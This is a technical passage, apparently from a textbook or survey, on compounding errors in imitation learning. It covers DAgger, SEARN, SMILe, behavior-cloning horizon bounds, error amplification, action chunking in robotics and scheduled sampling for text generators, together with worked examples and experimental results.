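1. Collect states in which runs begin, have the expert label them with the correct action, and train π₁ on them.
2. Let π₁ act for one step. Have the expert label the states that follow, and train π₂ on those.
3. Continue in the same way up to step T, so that π_t learns from states that π₁ to π_{t−1} produced.

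The earlier policies are fixed before π_t is trained, so π_t learns from the same kind of states it will be used on.

Forward training is the method in this section closest to a pipeline, since both use a separate model for each step and run the steps in a fixed order. Training a parser on the output of a finished tagger is essentially forward training with two steps, with the treebank's annotators as the expert. But forward training collects new runs for each policy, whereas pipeline developers usually train every stage on the same sentences, so they need out-of-fold predictions to keep the inputs realistic.

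The method is impractical for long runs because it needs T policies, trained one after another, and the developer cannot stop before the last one is finished. One lap of the kart game would take about a thousand policies. This is less of a problem for a three-stage pipeline, which needs three models anyway.

### The cost of one deviation

Forward training has a better guarantee than behavior cloning because it controls the error rate in states that the learner itself reaches. In this part, ε refers to that error rate. Let u be the most that a single action different from the expert's can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small u means high recoverability. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that

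J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Let π_{1:t} be a policy in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Then π_{1:0} is the expert alone and π_{1:T} is the learner alone, so the difference between them is a sum of T smaller differences:

J(π) − J(π\*) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [J(π_{1:t}) − J(π_{1:t−1})]

The two policies in each bracket reach the same states up to step t, because the learner has acted in both. At step t, the learner acts in one and the expert in the other, and the expert acts in both after that. If the learner and expert choose the same action at step t, the difference is zero, and otherwise it is at most u. Each bracket is therefore at most u times the chance that they disagree at step t. Those chances average ε, so the T brackets add up to at most uTε.

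How useful this bound is depends on u. If the cost counts wrong actions, u is 1, because an expert who takes over makes no further mistakes. Ross and colleagues add that u stays small, however long the run, if the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps. In the course-slide example, however, even an expert can't undo the wrong first choice, so u is nearly T and the bound is again about T²ε.

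A small u is not enough if the learner's own error rate is high. In the lamp example, u is 1 because someone who can see the lamp gives the right answer whatever the program last reported. But the program cannot detect when its last report was wrong, so over 100 steps its error rate on its own reports is 28.7% instead of 1%. That makes uTε 28.7 mistakes, the same number as before, and forward training cannot lower it. This is inherited error, because the wrong report has replaced information that the next step needs.

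### SEARN and SMILe

Long tasks need a single policy that works at every step. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) introduced SEARN, which moves gradually from an expert to a learned policy. The expert is a program with access to the correct labels in the training data. In each round, SEARN runs its current policy on the training examples. At every state the policy reaches, SEARN estimates how much worse the final output would be after each possible action than after the best one. It trains a classifier on these estimates and mixes it with the old policy, so that the classifier makes each decision with probability β and the old policy makes the rest. After the last round, SEARN removes the expert from the mixture.

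Daumé and colleagues proved that the loss grows almost linearly with T, but with impractical settings. The theorem sets β to 1/T³ and requires 2T³ ln T rounds, or about nine million for a sequence of 100 labels. They call these settings pessimistic and in practice choose β by testing on held-out data. They also note that with β = 1, SEARN closely resembles Cohen and Carvalho's stacked sequential learning when the task is to label a sequence. SEARN can also handle tasks in which one decision determines which others come up, while stacking assumes that the list of decisions is fixed in advance.

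Ross and Bagnell simplified the idea in SMILe, short for stochastic mixing iterative learning. The expert gives only the right action in each state, not the cost of every alternative. Each new policy learns to copy the expert in states that the current mixture reaches. The policy from round n makes a share α(1−α)^(n−1) of the decisions. This share shrinks with each round, so the largest belongs to the policy from round one, which is plain behavior cloning. With α = 0.1, that policy still makes about 11% of the decisions after 20 rounds, once the expert has been removed, or roughly one every two seconds in a game with five decisions per second.

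### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger (dataset aggregation) avoids this problem by combining the data from all rounds instead of the policies. Ross and colleagues give the following procedure:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any first policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form the mixture π_i = β_i π\* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step of a run, the expert acts with probability β_i, and otherwise the learner acts.
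3. Run π_i for T steps, usually several times, and record the states it reaches.
4. Have the expert supply the correct action for every recorded state, including those where the learner acted.
5. Add these states and actions to D, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_{i+1}, on all of D.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that performs best in validation.

The mixing rate β affects only which states enter the data, since the expert always provides the labels. Ross and colleagues typically set β to 1 in the first round, which makes that round behavior cloning. In the simplest version, β is 0 from then on and the learner acts alone. A developer can also lower β gradually, for example by halving it each round, so that weak early policies do not fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach. The theory requires only that the average of β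 over all rounds approaches zero.

According to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018), DAgger differs from SEARN mainly by reusing earlier data, whereas SEARN trains each new classifier only on data from the latest round. DAgger also ends with one policy that always acts the same way in the same state, so it can't randomly switch to a poor early policy.

### The no-regret argument

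Each time DAgger trains a new policy, the states the policy reaches change, so a low error rate on the collected data doesn't guarantee a low error rate in use. Ross and colleagues solve this by treating the rounds as an *online learning* problem, in which an algorithm commits to a choice in each round before its loss is revealed. In DAgger, the choice is a policy, and the loss is its error in the states it reaches.

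The algorithm's *regret* is its average loss over all rounds minus that of the single policy that would have done best over those rounds. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its regret, γ_N, shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds N grows. Follow-the-Leader always picks the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. It is no-regret if the loss function is strongly convex, meaning that the function curves upward in every direction like a bowl. DAgger uses Follow-the-Leader when it trains on all of D in line 6.

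Now let ε_N be the average loss of the best policy in hindsight, and suppose that the learner acts alone. By the definition of regret, the average loss of the N policies, each measured in the states that it reached itself, is at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one of them must be as good as the average. This policy has a low error rate in its own states, which is exactly what the uTε bound requires. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one policy π̂ satisfies

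J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that does not grow with T. If the expert acts for part of the time, the recorded states differ somewhat from those that the learner would reach alone. That adds another term to the bound, which becomes negligible over many rounds as β falls.

### What the guarantee assumes

The error rate in this bound, ε_N, differs from ε, the error rate in the behavior cloning bound. The best policy in hindsight has to do well on the states from every round, including the odd ones that weak early policies reached. That is usually harder than copying the expert in the expert's own states. With T = 100 and u = 2, for example, DAgger has the better bound only if ε_N is less than 50 times ε.

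No policy can keep ε_N low if the expert relies on information that the learner lacks. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, faced this problem with a robot arm that pushes objects aside to reach a target. The expert is a program that knows where every object is, but the learner relies on a camera, and the arm often blocks its view. Two situations that require different pushes can therefore look identical to the learner. The researchers gave the learner a memory, along with a prediction, made before the first push, of how the objects would move. These replace some of the missing information.

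The expert must also be able to label any state the learner reaches. A planning program can do this easily, but people often find it difficult. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constant switching between a policy's actions and an expert's makes the system oscillate, so the expert has trouble giving good corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take control and when to give it back. In a pipeline, a state may have no correct label, as when a database query needs a column an earlier stage has dropped.

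The no-regret assumption can also fail. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) studies learners that directly minimize the number of wrong actions. This number is not a convex function of a policy's parameters, because a tiny change in them can flip a decision. The paper constructs tasks in which any learner that must choose its policies from a fixed class has total regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret never goes to zero. Letting the learner choose mixtures of policies from the class avoids this problem. The strongly convex case does not cover neural networks either, so confidence in DAgger for them rests mainly on experiments.

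The main theorem also assumes an unlimited number of runs per round. For limited data, Ross and colleagues prove a version that holds with high probability and needs on the order of T² runs, though they think a number closer to T might be enough. This version's bound depends on the best policy's training error, which nobody knows in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, therefore warns against reading DAgger's bounds as a guarantee of good performance from a given amount of data.

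### The kart and Mario experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, an open-source racing game. The kart drove at a fixed speed on a track floating in space, and whenever it fell off, the game put it back in the middle. A person with a joystick acted as the expert. The learner was a linear model that set the steering five times a second from a small color image of the scene. Training ran for 20 rounds of one lap each, with about 1,000 labeled images per round.

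Behavior cloning did not improve as the person drove more laps, because most laps were very similar and additional ones taught the model nothing about recovering from its own mistakes. The policy from SMILe did somewhat better but still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The policy from DAgger almost never fell off after five rounds and did not fall off at all after 15.

The second test used Super Mario Bros., in which the player runs and jumps through a level with enemies and gaps. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of its actions exactly. The learner received only a description of Mario's surroundings and recent actions, and five times a second it chose which of four buttons to press. Ross and colleagues collected 5,000 labeled states in each of 20 rounds and measured the average distance Mario covered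 in randomly generated levels of about 4,200 to 4,300 units.

DAgger covered 2,980 units when the learner acted alone from the second round, and 3,030 when β halved each round. Both versions beat SMILe and SEARN at every setting the researchers tried. When β fell by only 10% per round, DAgger learned much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment ended.

Behavior cloning failed in Mario because the planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The learner sometimes jumped too late and got stuck against an obstacle. More recordings of the planner could not help, because none of them would contain this situation. With DAgger, the learner got stuck during data collection, and the planner labeled those states with the actions that would free Mario. The researchers suggest that the gradual version did slightly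 better because the planner occasionally freed Mario in the early rounds, which gave the dataset a wider variety of states and fewer copies of the same one.

Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested more directly whether the source of the states matters by giving behavior cloning and DAgger 26,373 labels each. Their simulated robot retrieved the target in 66.7% of scenes with behavior cloning, which trained only on the expert's states, and in 87.8% with DAgger, which also trained on states the learner had reached. The final version of the learner, also trained with DAgger, succeeded in 90.7% of scenes, and the expert in 96.7%. The expert was a program, so extra labels needed no human effort. A stronger language model can play the same role for software agents, as a later section describes.

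### Handwriting: one machine-made input

In the third experiment, the program read handwritten words one letter at a time. The dataset contains about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters, already cut into separate images. Ross and colleagues trained on nine tenths of the data, tested on the rest, and repeated this for each tenth. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, a standard method that separates classes with straight boundaries. Its input was the 128 black or white pixels of the current letter and, in two of the three versions, the letter it had just predicted.

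| Version | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 82% |
| Previous letter added, trained on correct previous letters | 83.6% |
| Previous letter added, trained with DAgger | 85.5% |

Using the previous letter as an input raised accuracy by about 1.6 points when the classifier had trained on correct letters and by about 3.5 points with DAgger. DAgger roughly doubled the benefit, but this added only 1.9 points. Ross and colleagues do not report accuracy with correct previous letters at test time, so we cannot tell how much of the accuracy lost to wrong letters DAgger recovered.

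A large effect was unlikely in handwriting recognition, because only one of the classifier's inputs comes from its own earlier output. If it misreads a letter, the next image is unaffected and usually clear enough to identify the next letter, whereas a steering error changes the kart's whole next image. The words also average only about eight letters, so an error can affect few later predictions.

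A small calculation shows how much the other inputs matter. Let ε be the error rate after a correct previous letter and δ the error rate after a wrong one. In a long sequence, the overall error rate e settles where

e = (1 − e)·ε + e·δ, which gives e = ε/(1 − δ + ε)

Suppose the classifier misreads 14% of letters after a correct one and 30% after a wrong one. Its overall error rate is then 16.7%, so wrong previous letters add only 2.7 points, and the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the length of the text. In the lamp example, ε is 1% and δ is 99%, because a wrong report almost always leads to another. The same formula gives an error rate of 50%.

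The handwriting results also suggest that simpler methods can be enough when a model's outputs have little influence on its later inputs. SEARN with β = 1, which replaces the whole policy in every round, was unstable in Mario but did about as well as DAgger on handwriting. Ross and colleagues explain that the policy influences only a small part of the handwriting input, so replacing it changes little of what the next policy receives. Methods that moved away from the expert slowly, such as SMILe with α = 0.1, did significantly worse in the same 20 rounds.

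Daumé and colleagues had reported a larger improvement on the same data, from 82.4% for separate letters to 90.6% with SEARN. But their system kept ten candidate readings of each word while reading it, whereas Ross and colleagues' system committed to one letter at a time. The SEARN comparison also combines the benefits of looking at neighboring letters and of training on predicted ones.

Even a single predicted input can lead to widespread errors. Cohen and Carvalho's email program also took just one predicted label as input, but its mistakes spread through whole messages because it had learned to rely heavily on that label. The handwriting classifier has to rely mostly on the image because the previous letter is a weaker clue, leaving many possibilities for the next one.

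## When offline imitation avoids the quadratic penalty, and when it does worse

DAgger is an *online* method because it needs the expert during training, while behavior cloning works *offline*, from recordings alone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty under certain conditions, without extra labels. This result contrasts with the T²ε bound, which suggests that offline learning falls far behind as runs get longer.

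They measure *regret*, the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. Let n be the number of recorded expert runs and R the largest total reward a run can earn. The *policy class*, Π, is the set of policies that training can choose from, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. Their main theorem assumes that the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and that Π contains the expert's policy.

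Training minimizes the *logarithmic loss*, or log loss. At each recorded step this is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Developers usually train language models with the same loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy then satisfies

regret ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon can affect this bound only through R and |Π|. If a task has a single score at the end, such as whether a generated program passes its tests, R is 1, and longer runs don't require more recordings. With *dense rewards*, where every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T. In the older analysis, the bound grew in proportion to T for a single score and T² for dense rewards. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so Foster and colleagues also prove versions that replace log|Π| with other measures of the class's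 complexity.

### Counting runs instead of steps

A simplified case shows why T disappears. Suppose every policy in Π is deterministic, and training finds one that matches the expert at every recorded step. Let d be the chance that a policy differs from the expert at least once during a run. Such a policy matches the expert in all n recorded runs with probability (1 − d)^n, which is at most e^(−dn). The chance that any of the |Π| policies differs this often and still matches every recording is therefore at most |Π|e^(−dn). Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy has

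d ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n

Its regret is at most Rd, because it loses nothing in runs where it always acts as the expert would, and at most R in the others.

The bound holds even though the recordings show only states that the expert reached. As in the T²ε argument, the two policies pass through the same states until they first differ, so the chance that they ever differ is the same whichever one is in control. Later mistakes do not increase the bound, because it already counts the whole run as lost.

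With a million policies, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 5%, d is at most 1.7%. The older analysis uses the same data to bound the error rate per step, also at 1.7%, and then multiplies by T. Over 100 steps that gives a bound of 168%, which rules nothing out.

The T²ε bound is still correct. But the flawed policy in the course-slide example makes its irreversible wrong choice in 10% of runs, so 30 recordings would have about a 96% chance of exposing the flaw.

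Log loss matters when policies output probabilities or when training does not fit the recordings perfectly. If a policy's loss, summed over a run, is e higher than the best in the class, the bound rises only in proportion to Re. But if the excess is fixed at every step, e grows with T, and so does the bound.

### Experiments with longer runs

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by recording neural-network experts for different numbers of steps. The learner started from random weights but had the same architecture as the expert, so the learner's policy class contained the expert's policy. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward per run was at most 1 at every horizon.

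In Walker2d, a simulation in which a stick figure walks by moving its joints, regret stayed about the same as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, regret fell slightly. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer runs helped because n runs of T steps contain nT labeled steps, and one policy can learn from all of them if the task stays equally difficult throughout.

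Regret did rise with the horizon in a text-generation task. A small transformer received a sequence of opening and closing brackets and had to add the missing closing brackets in the right order, earning a reward only if the whole sequence was valid. Longer sequences need a more complex expert because they have more open brackets to track. Foster and colleagues estimated this complexity from the size of the expert network's weights and found that it also rose with the horizon. In a simple driving game, both the estimate and the regret rose much less. This supports their explanation, but weight size is an indirect measure, and two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

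The experiments do not show that log loss is essential. Training with squared error, the average squared difference from the expert's actions, worked about as well as log loss in Walker2d and the driving game. In BeamRider, squared error failed to train a useful policy, possibly because of numerical problems.

### One shared policy or one per step

A single policy used at every step can learn from all T steps of each recording. If every step has its own policy, each one gets only a single example per recording. With |Π_h| policies to choose from at step h, the number of combinations is the product of these numbers over all steps, so log|Π| is a sum of T terms. The upper bounds then differ by a factor of T:

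| | Shared policy | Separate policy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R | R · log\|Π\| / n | T · R · log max\|Π_h\| / n |
| Dense rewards (R = T) | T · log\|Π\| / n | T² · log max\|Π_h\| / n |

For example, with 1,000 candidate policies, log|Π| is 6.9 if all steps share one policy and 691 if each of 100 steps has its own. The quadratic growth in the last cell does occur in some tasks. Foster and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no offline method can avoid it when each step has its own table listing an action for every state.

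A pipeline of separately trained models resembles the right-hand column, because the tagger's training examples don't help train the parser. This suggests that each additional trained stage increases the amount of data needed, while extra calls to one shared model may not. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it covers policies that all learn from the same n complete runs, and pipeline stages often learn from different datasets. For example, a speech recognizer may have far more training examples than the translator that follows it.

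Even if the inference holds, the penalty is small for short pipelines. With three stages and one score for the final output, the bound is three times the bound for a single stage of the same complexity. Quadratic growth requires many separately trained steps with a reward at each one, which is unusual in a pipeline.

The assumption that the class contains the expert is a bigger obstacle. Even the good taggers in the parsing experiments made mistakes, and more data would not necessarily make them match the linguists' tags exactly. The theorem also treats a run as lost after the first error, whereas a parser usually gets most of a sentence right despite one wrong tag. The theorem is therefore of little use for estimating how much a pipeline gains when later stages train on machine-produced inputs.

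### When an expert's labels still help

Whether online labels help depends partly on recoverability. Foster and colleagues express this with a number μ, the counterpart of u in the DAgger bound, measured in lost reward instead of added cost:

μ = max [Q\*(x, π\*(x)) − Q\*(x, a)]₊

Here Q\*(x, a) is the expected remaining reward after action a in state x if the expert makes every later decision. The maximum is over all states, actions and steps, and the plus sign means negative values count as zero.

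Foster and colleagues prove that a version of DAgger that uses log loss has a regret bound of order μ · Σ log|Π_h| / n, ignoring a small logarithmic factor, where the sum runs over all T steps. The table compares this with offline learning for dense rewards, T = 100 and μ = 2. Each entry is a multiple of log|Π_h| / n, where |Π_h| is the number of candidate policies at one step.

| | Offline | Online |
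|---|---|---|
| Shared policy | 100 | 200 |
| Separate policy per step | 10,000 | 200 |

Online labels reduce the bound by a factor of 50 when policies are separate, but do not improve it when the policy is shared. DAgger's larger bound in the shared case does not mean it would perform worse in practice. Foster and colleagues also construct a task with two states, two actions and μ = 1 in which no method, online or offline, can guarantee regret below the order of T/n. Online learning therefore has no general advantage for shared policies, although it can help in particular tasks.

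One such task has only two steps. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the learner can easily correct a bad first action at the second step. An offline learner has to learn the complicated pattern, because the recordings never show what to do after a bad first action. DAgger can do poorly at the first step and learn the correction instead, which takes far fewer runs. Online learning can also help if the learner visits a state that the expert avoids but that reveals which policy the expert is using. Ordinary DAgger would miss this opportunity because it does not explore deliberately.

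If the expert sometimes acts differently in the same state, as a human writer does, regret falls more slowly as the number of recorded runs grows. For a task with one final score, regret is of order √(log|Π|/n), which still doesn't depend on the horizon. For dense rewards, the worst case is T · √(log|Π|/n), so the number of runs must grow in proportion to T² to keep regret constant. Online labels cannot improve this in general either.

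### When no model in the class matches the expert

A student model may be too small to reproduce its teacher, or a robot may lack information that its human demonstrator had. The policy class is then *misspecified*, meaning it does not contain the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how much worse a trained policy can be than the best policy in such a class.

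They compare policies by squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently two policies distribute probability over complete runs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if the policies never produce the same run. The guarantee they seek has the form

distance(learned, expert) ≤ C · distance(best in class, expert) + statistical error

The statistical error vanishes as the number of recordings grows. C is the *approximation ratio*, and *error amplification* here means that C grows with T. If the best available policy is at distance 0.001 and C is 100, training can return a policy at distance 0.1 even with unlimited data.

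Log loss can cause this by penalizing rare failures too heavily. Suppose model A copies the expert exactly in 999 of 1,000 equally common situations, but in the other one it gives each of the expert's 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a tenth of the correct probability. That adds 100 × log 10, or about 230, to the loss in that situation and 0.23 to the average. Model B is slightly wrong in every situation and has an average excess loss of 0.20. Training will therefore favor B, even though A behaves exactly like the expert 99.9% of the time. If A gave even one of the expert's tokens a probability of zero, its average loss would be infinite.

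Rohatgi and colleagues prove that log loss can have an approximation ratio of order T even when no model assigns extremely small probabilities. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator can avoid this amplification in principle. It compares every model with every rival on complete runs and chooses the one whose worst comparison is least bad. Each run contributes a score between −1 and 1, so one disastrous run cannot outweigh hundreds of good ones. The method's approximation ratio is a constant independent of T. But training has to search over pairs of models, which makes the method impractical for large policy classes.

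More practical methods face two limits. The first applies to any method whose loss adds up a separate term for each token or step. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a task in which all such methods have a ratio of at least order T when each step has its own policy. The result also covers forward training, so training each stage on the output of the earlier ones does not always prevent amplification. But the best policy in their construction is only 2^(−T) away from the expert, so with 100 steps, even a hundredfold increase in that distance would be far too small to notice. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that errors are amplified in typical pipelines.

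The second limit is computing time. For a simple kind of language model, in which training adjusts only the weights on fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can keep C constant. Their proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that computers cannot efficiently learn a certain hidden rule from examples with random errors. It does not rule out an efficient algorithm that achieves a ratio such as √T.

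A compromise is to learn tokens in blocks of K, which reduces the ratio from order T to order T/K, but the required data and computing time grow steeply with K. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for simple models with a vocabulary of two tokens.

Access to the teacher model's probabilities can also help. Mixing a small share of them into the student's predictions during training prevents infinite losses and, with an added validation step, reduces the ratio to roughly T. The cryptographic argument does not apply here, so a better method may exist. Rohatgi and colleagues also leave open whether online methods other than forward training can avoid the factor of T.

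### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The log-loss theorem counts any difference from the expert as a failure. That is reasonable for buttons or words, but a steering angle will almost never match the expert's exactly. In a simple curve-fitting task from *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), a learner given n exact examples can get within about 1/n of the correct value on average, yet its chance of an exact match is still zero. The chance d of at least one difference in a run is then 1, so the bound Rd allows the learner to lose everything.

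Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small differences between the learner's actions and the expert's can lead to errors that grow exponentially. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies out quickly both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control.

Their proof uses two machines that look the same in the expert's recordings. Each machine's state has two coordinates, x and y, and an action can add to or subtract from either one. With one choice of the proof's settings, x changes as follows if nobody acts:

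- machine 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y
- machine 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y

Both machines return to rest on their own. Machine 1 does so because y pulls x back. All the recordings start with x = 0, and on both machines the expert subtracts 0.75y to keep x there. A learner that copies this action also cancels the pull that made machine 1 stable.

Suppose a small mistake moves x away from zero. The learner responds by adding a times x, so each step multiplies the mistake by 1.5 + a on machine 1 or by −0.875 + a on machine 2. The expert would remove the mistake at once, using a = −1.5 on the first machine and a = 0.875 on the second. But the recordings contain no such corrections, and the learner is not told which machine it is controlling. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which makes the mistake 1.1875 times as large at every step on either machine. After 20 steps it is 31 times as large,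 and after 50 steps more than 5,000 times.

The full theorem shows that, for some tasks of this kind, error grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. This holds for every offline training method if the resulting policy responds smoothly to the state, has no memory, and adds either no random noise or noise with the same distribution in every state. If the system itself is unstable, the worst-case growth is 2^T, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that no offline method can avoid this, whatever type of policy it produces.

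These results do not cover online methods. In the example, one expert label for a state with x ≠ 0 would show the correct response. Offline learning can also work if the recordings are varied enough. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavior cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out in all directions. The exponential result also describes the worst case, and regret stayed steady in Walker2d, which has continuous actions too.

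Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system like the one in their proof. With more training, ordinary behavior cloning became more accurate on held-out recordings but worse at controlling the system. Random actions eventually did better than any learned policy, because the system was stable and so their effects died out. *Diffusion policies*, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, did better than ordinary behavior cloning. Their errors did not grow exponentially when they also used *action chunking*, which means carrying out several planned actions before observing the state again. The policy cannot react to its own mistakes during a chunk, so the system's stability has time to reduce them.

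### A robot test of action chunking

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes chunking as a remedy for compounding errors in continuous control. Robots often perform better when they execute several actions at a time, but reducing compounding errors is only one possible reason. The paper also proposes adding noise to the expert's actions while recording the actions the expert intended, so that the data include recoveries from small deviations.

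Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. A human demonstrator remembers what has happened, while many robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames. If the demonstrator pauses for ten frames before inserting a part, the policy cannot tell how long it has been waiting. It may keep waiting or repeat the same alignment movement until time runs out. Executing a long sequence of actions gets the policy past the pause before it has to decide again.

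In four simulated tasks, diffusion policies saw two frames and planned 15 actions. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best when they executed several actions before observing again, while those trained on experts without memory did best when they executed one action or only slightly more. In a furniture-assembly task, adding pauses and repeated movements to a programmed expert made longer action sequences useful again.

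Zeng and colleagues then used this furniture task to test the role of compounding errors directly. They applied HG-DAgger, the variant with expert takeovers. If long sequences help mainly by reducing compounding errors, corrections should benefit policies that execute short sequences most. The best sequence length should then move toward one action. The procedure was:

1. Train a policy on 200 demonstrations and run it until it has failed 50 times.
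2. Have a person mark the moment when each failed run began to go wrong.
3. Restart from those moments with the programmed expert in control, and add 40 successful corrections to the data.
4. Retrain the policy, and repeat the process for three rounds in all.

They did this separately for five sequence lengths, from 1 to 15 actions, and for programmed experts with and without memory. One person marked all 1,500 failed runs. The best sequence length became slightly shorter with the memoryless expert but didn't noticeably change with the expert that had memory. The corrections reduced failures such as missing the hole when inserting the table leg, but the robot still repeated its alignment movements. This was a case of inherited error, because the corrections came from an expert with memory and the policy still lacked the same information.

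Compounding errors mattered more when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, even a policy trained on the memoryless expert did best when it executed four actions at a time. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 made shorter sequences only slightly more favorable.

Zeng and colleagues also tried adding noise during data collection. This raised success rates at some settings but produced no clear shift toward shorter sequences. They caution that the noise may have made the expert's intentions harder to infer. Their conclusion conflicts with an experiment in the 2025 chunking paper, where long sequences helped even with a memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiment may have used too little training data, or that keeping only successful runs from an expert that succeeded about 70% of the time made its behavior appear to depend on the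 past. They did not test either explanation on the earlier task.

If missing history is the problem, showing the policy more frames should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this on two tasks with real two-armed robots, dispensing one pill from a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Frames seen | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions | 8 actions |
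|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill | 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Pill | 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| Paper slip | 2 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip | 8 | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| Paper slip | 12 | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With two frames, executing eight actions at a time worked best in both tasks. With eight frames, executing two worked best, probably because the robot could stop tipping the bottle as soon as a pill fell out or adjust when the paper bent. Performance fell again with 12 frames, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the larger amount of data needed to learn from longer histories. With only 20 trials, the 95% interval for the 90% result runs from 70% to 97%. But shorter sequences also worked better in all four simulated tasks when the policies received enough frames.

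## Image captions and text generation: scheduled sampling

A text generator writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the tokens it has already written. Developers usually train it on human-written text, where it predicts each token from the true tokens before it, a method called *teacher forcing*. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that teacher forcing is equivalent to behavior cloning with log loss. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the human writer is the expert.

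The model is trained on true prefixes, but in use it has to continue prefixes that it wrote itself. This input shift is called *exposure bias*. For example, a captioning model that mistakes a horse for a cow may write "a man riding a cow" and then have to finish a sentence unlike any in its training data.

### The procedure

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed training on a mixture of true tokens and the model's own. The gold-token probability, q, sets the proportions:

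1. Take a small batch of training examples, such as images with their captions.
2. At each position, give the model the true previous token with probability q. Otherwise, give it the token that it predicts for that position, which can be its most likely choice or a random draw from its probabilities.
3. Have the model predict the next token, and compute the loss against the next token of the original caption, whatever the model has just read.
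4. Update the model, lower q slightly and continue with the next batch.

An untrained model's predictions are close to random, so q starts near 1 and falls as the model improves. Bengio and colleagues give three schedules, where i is the number of batches so far and k and c are settings that the developer chooses:

- linear decay: q = max(q_min, k − ci)
- exponential decay: q = kⁱ, with k below 1
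- inverse sigmoid decay: q = k/(k + e^(i/k)), with k at least 1

The table compares them using invented settings that all bring q to about one half after 7,000 batches.

| Batches | Linear (k = 1, c = 1/14,000) | Exponential (k = 0.9999) | Inverse sigmoid (k = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3,500 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 7,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10,500 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
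| 14,000 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The inverse sigmoid schedule keeps almost all the true tokens at first, then quickly replaces them with the model's own. Bengio and colleagues used it for captions and parsing. They also tried making the random choice once per caption instead of once per token, but this did much worse, probably because it let errors build up over whole captions early in training.

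### Captions and the random-token control

The captioning model was trained on 75,000 photographs, each with five human-written captions, and tested on 5,000 others. BLEU-4 is a version of BLEU, and CIDEr is a similar measure designed for captions.

| Tokens that replace true ones in training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| The model's own, on a schedule | 30.6 | 92.1 |
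| Random words, on a schedule | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| The model's own, always (q = 0) | 11.2 | 49.7 |

One model trained with scheduled sampling nearly matched the BLEU-4 score of an ensemble of ten baseline models, which was 30.7. Bengio and colleagues also used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 captioning competition.

The random words were a control. They make the previous word a less reliable clue, so the model has to depend more on the image, but they don't expose the model to its own mistakes. Random words alone produced 22% of the gain on BLEU-4 and 54% of the gain on CIDEr, so part of the benefit seems to be regularization, as with the placeholders in the Chinese–English translation experiments.

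The rest may come from practice with realistic mistakes, but the control does not establish this because the two methods also differ in how much they disturb the input. The model's own token is often the true one or a sensible alternative, while a word drawn at random from a vocabulary of 8,857 almost never fits. Bengio and colleagues also give only one score per method, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

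### Parse trees and speech

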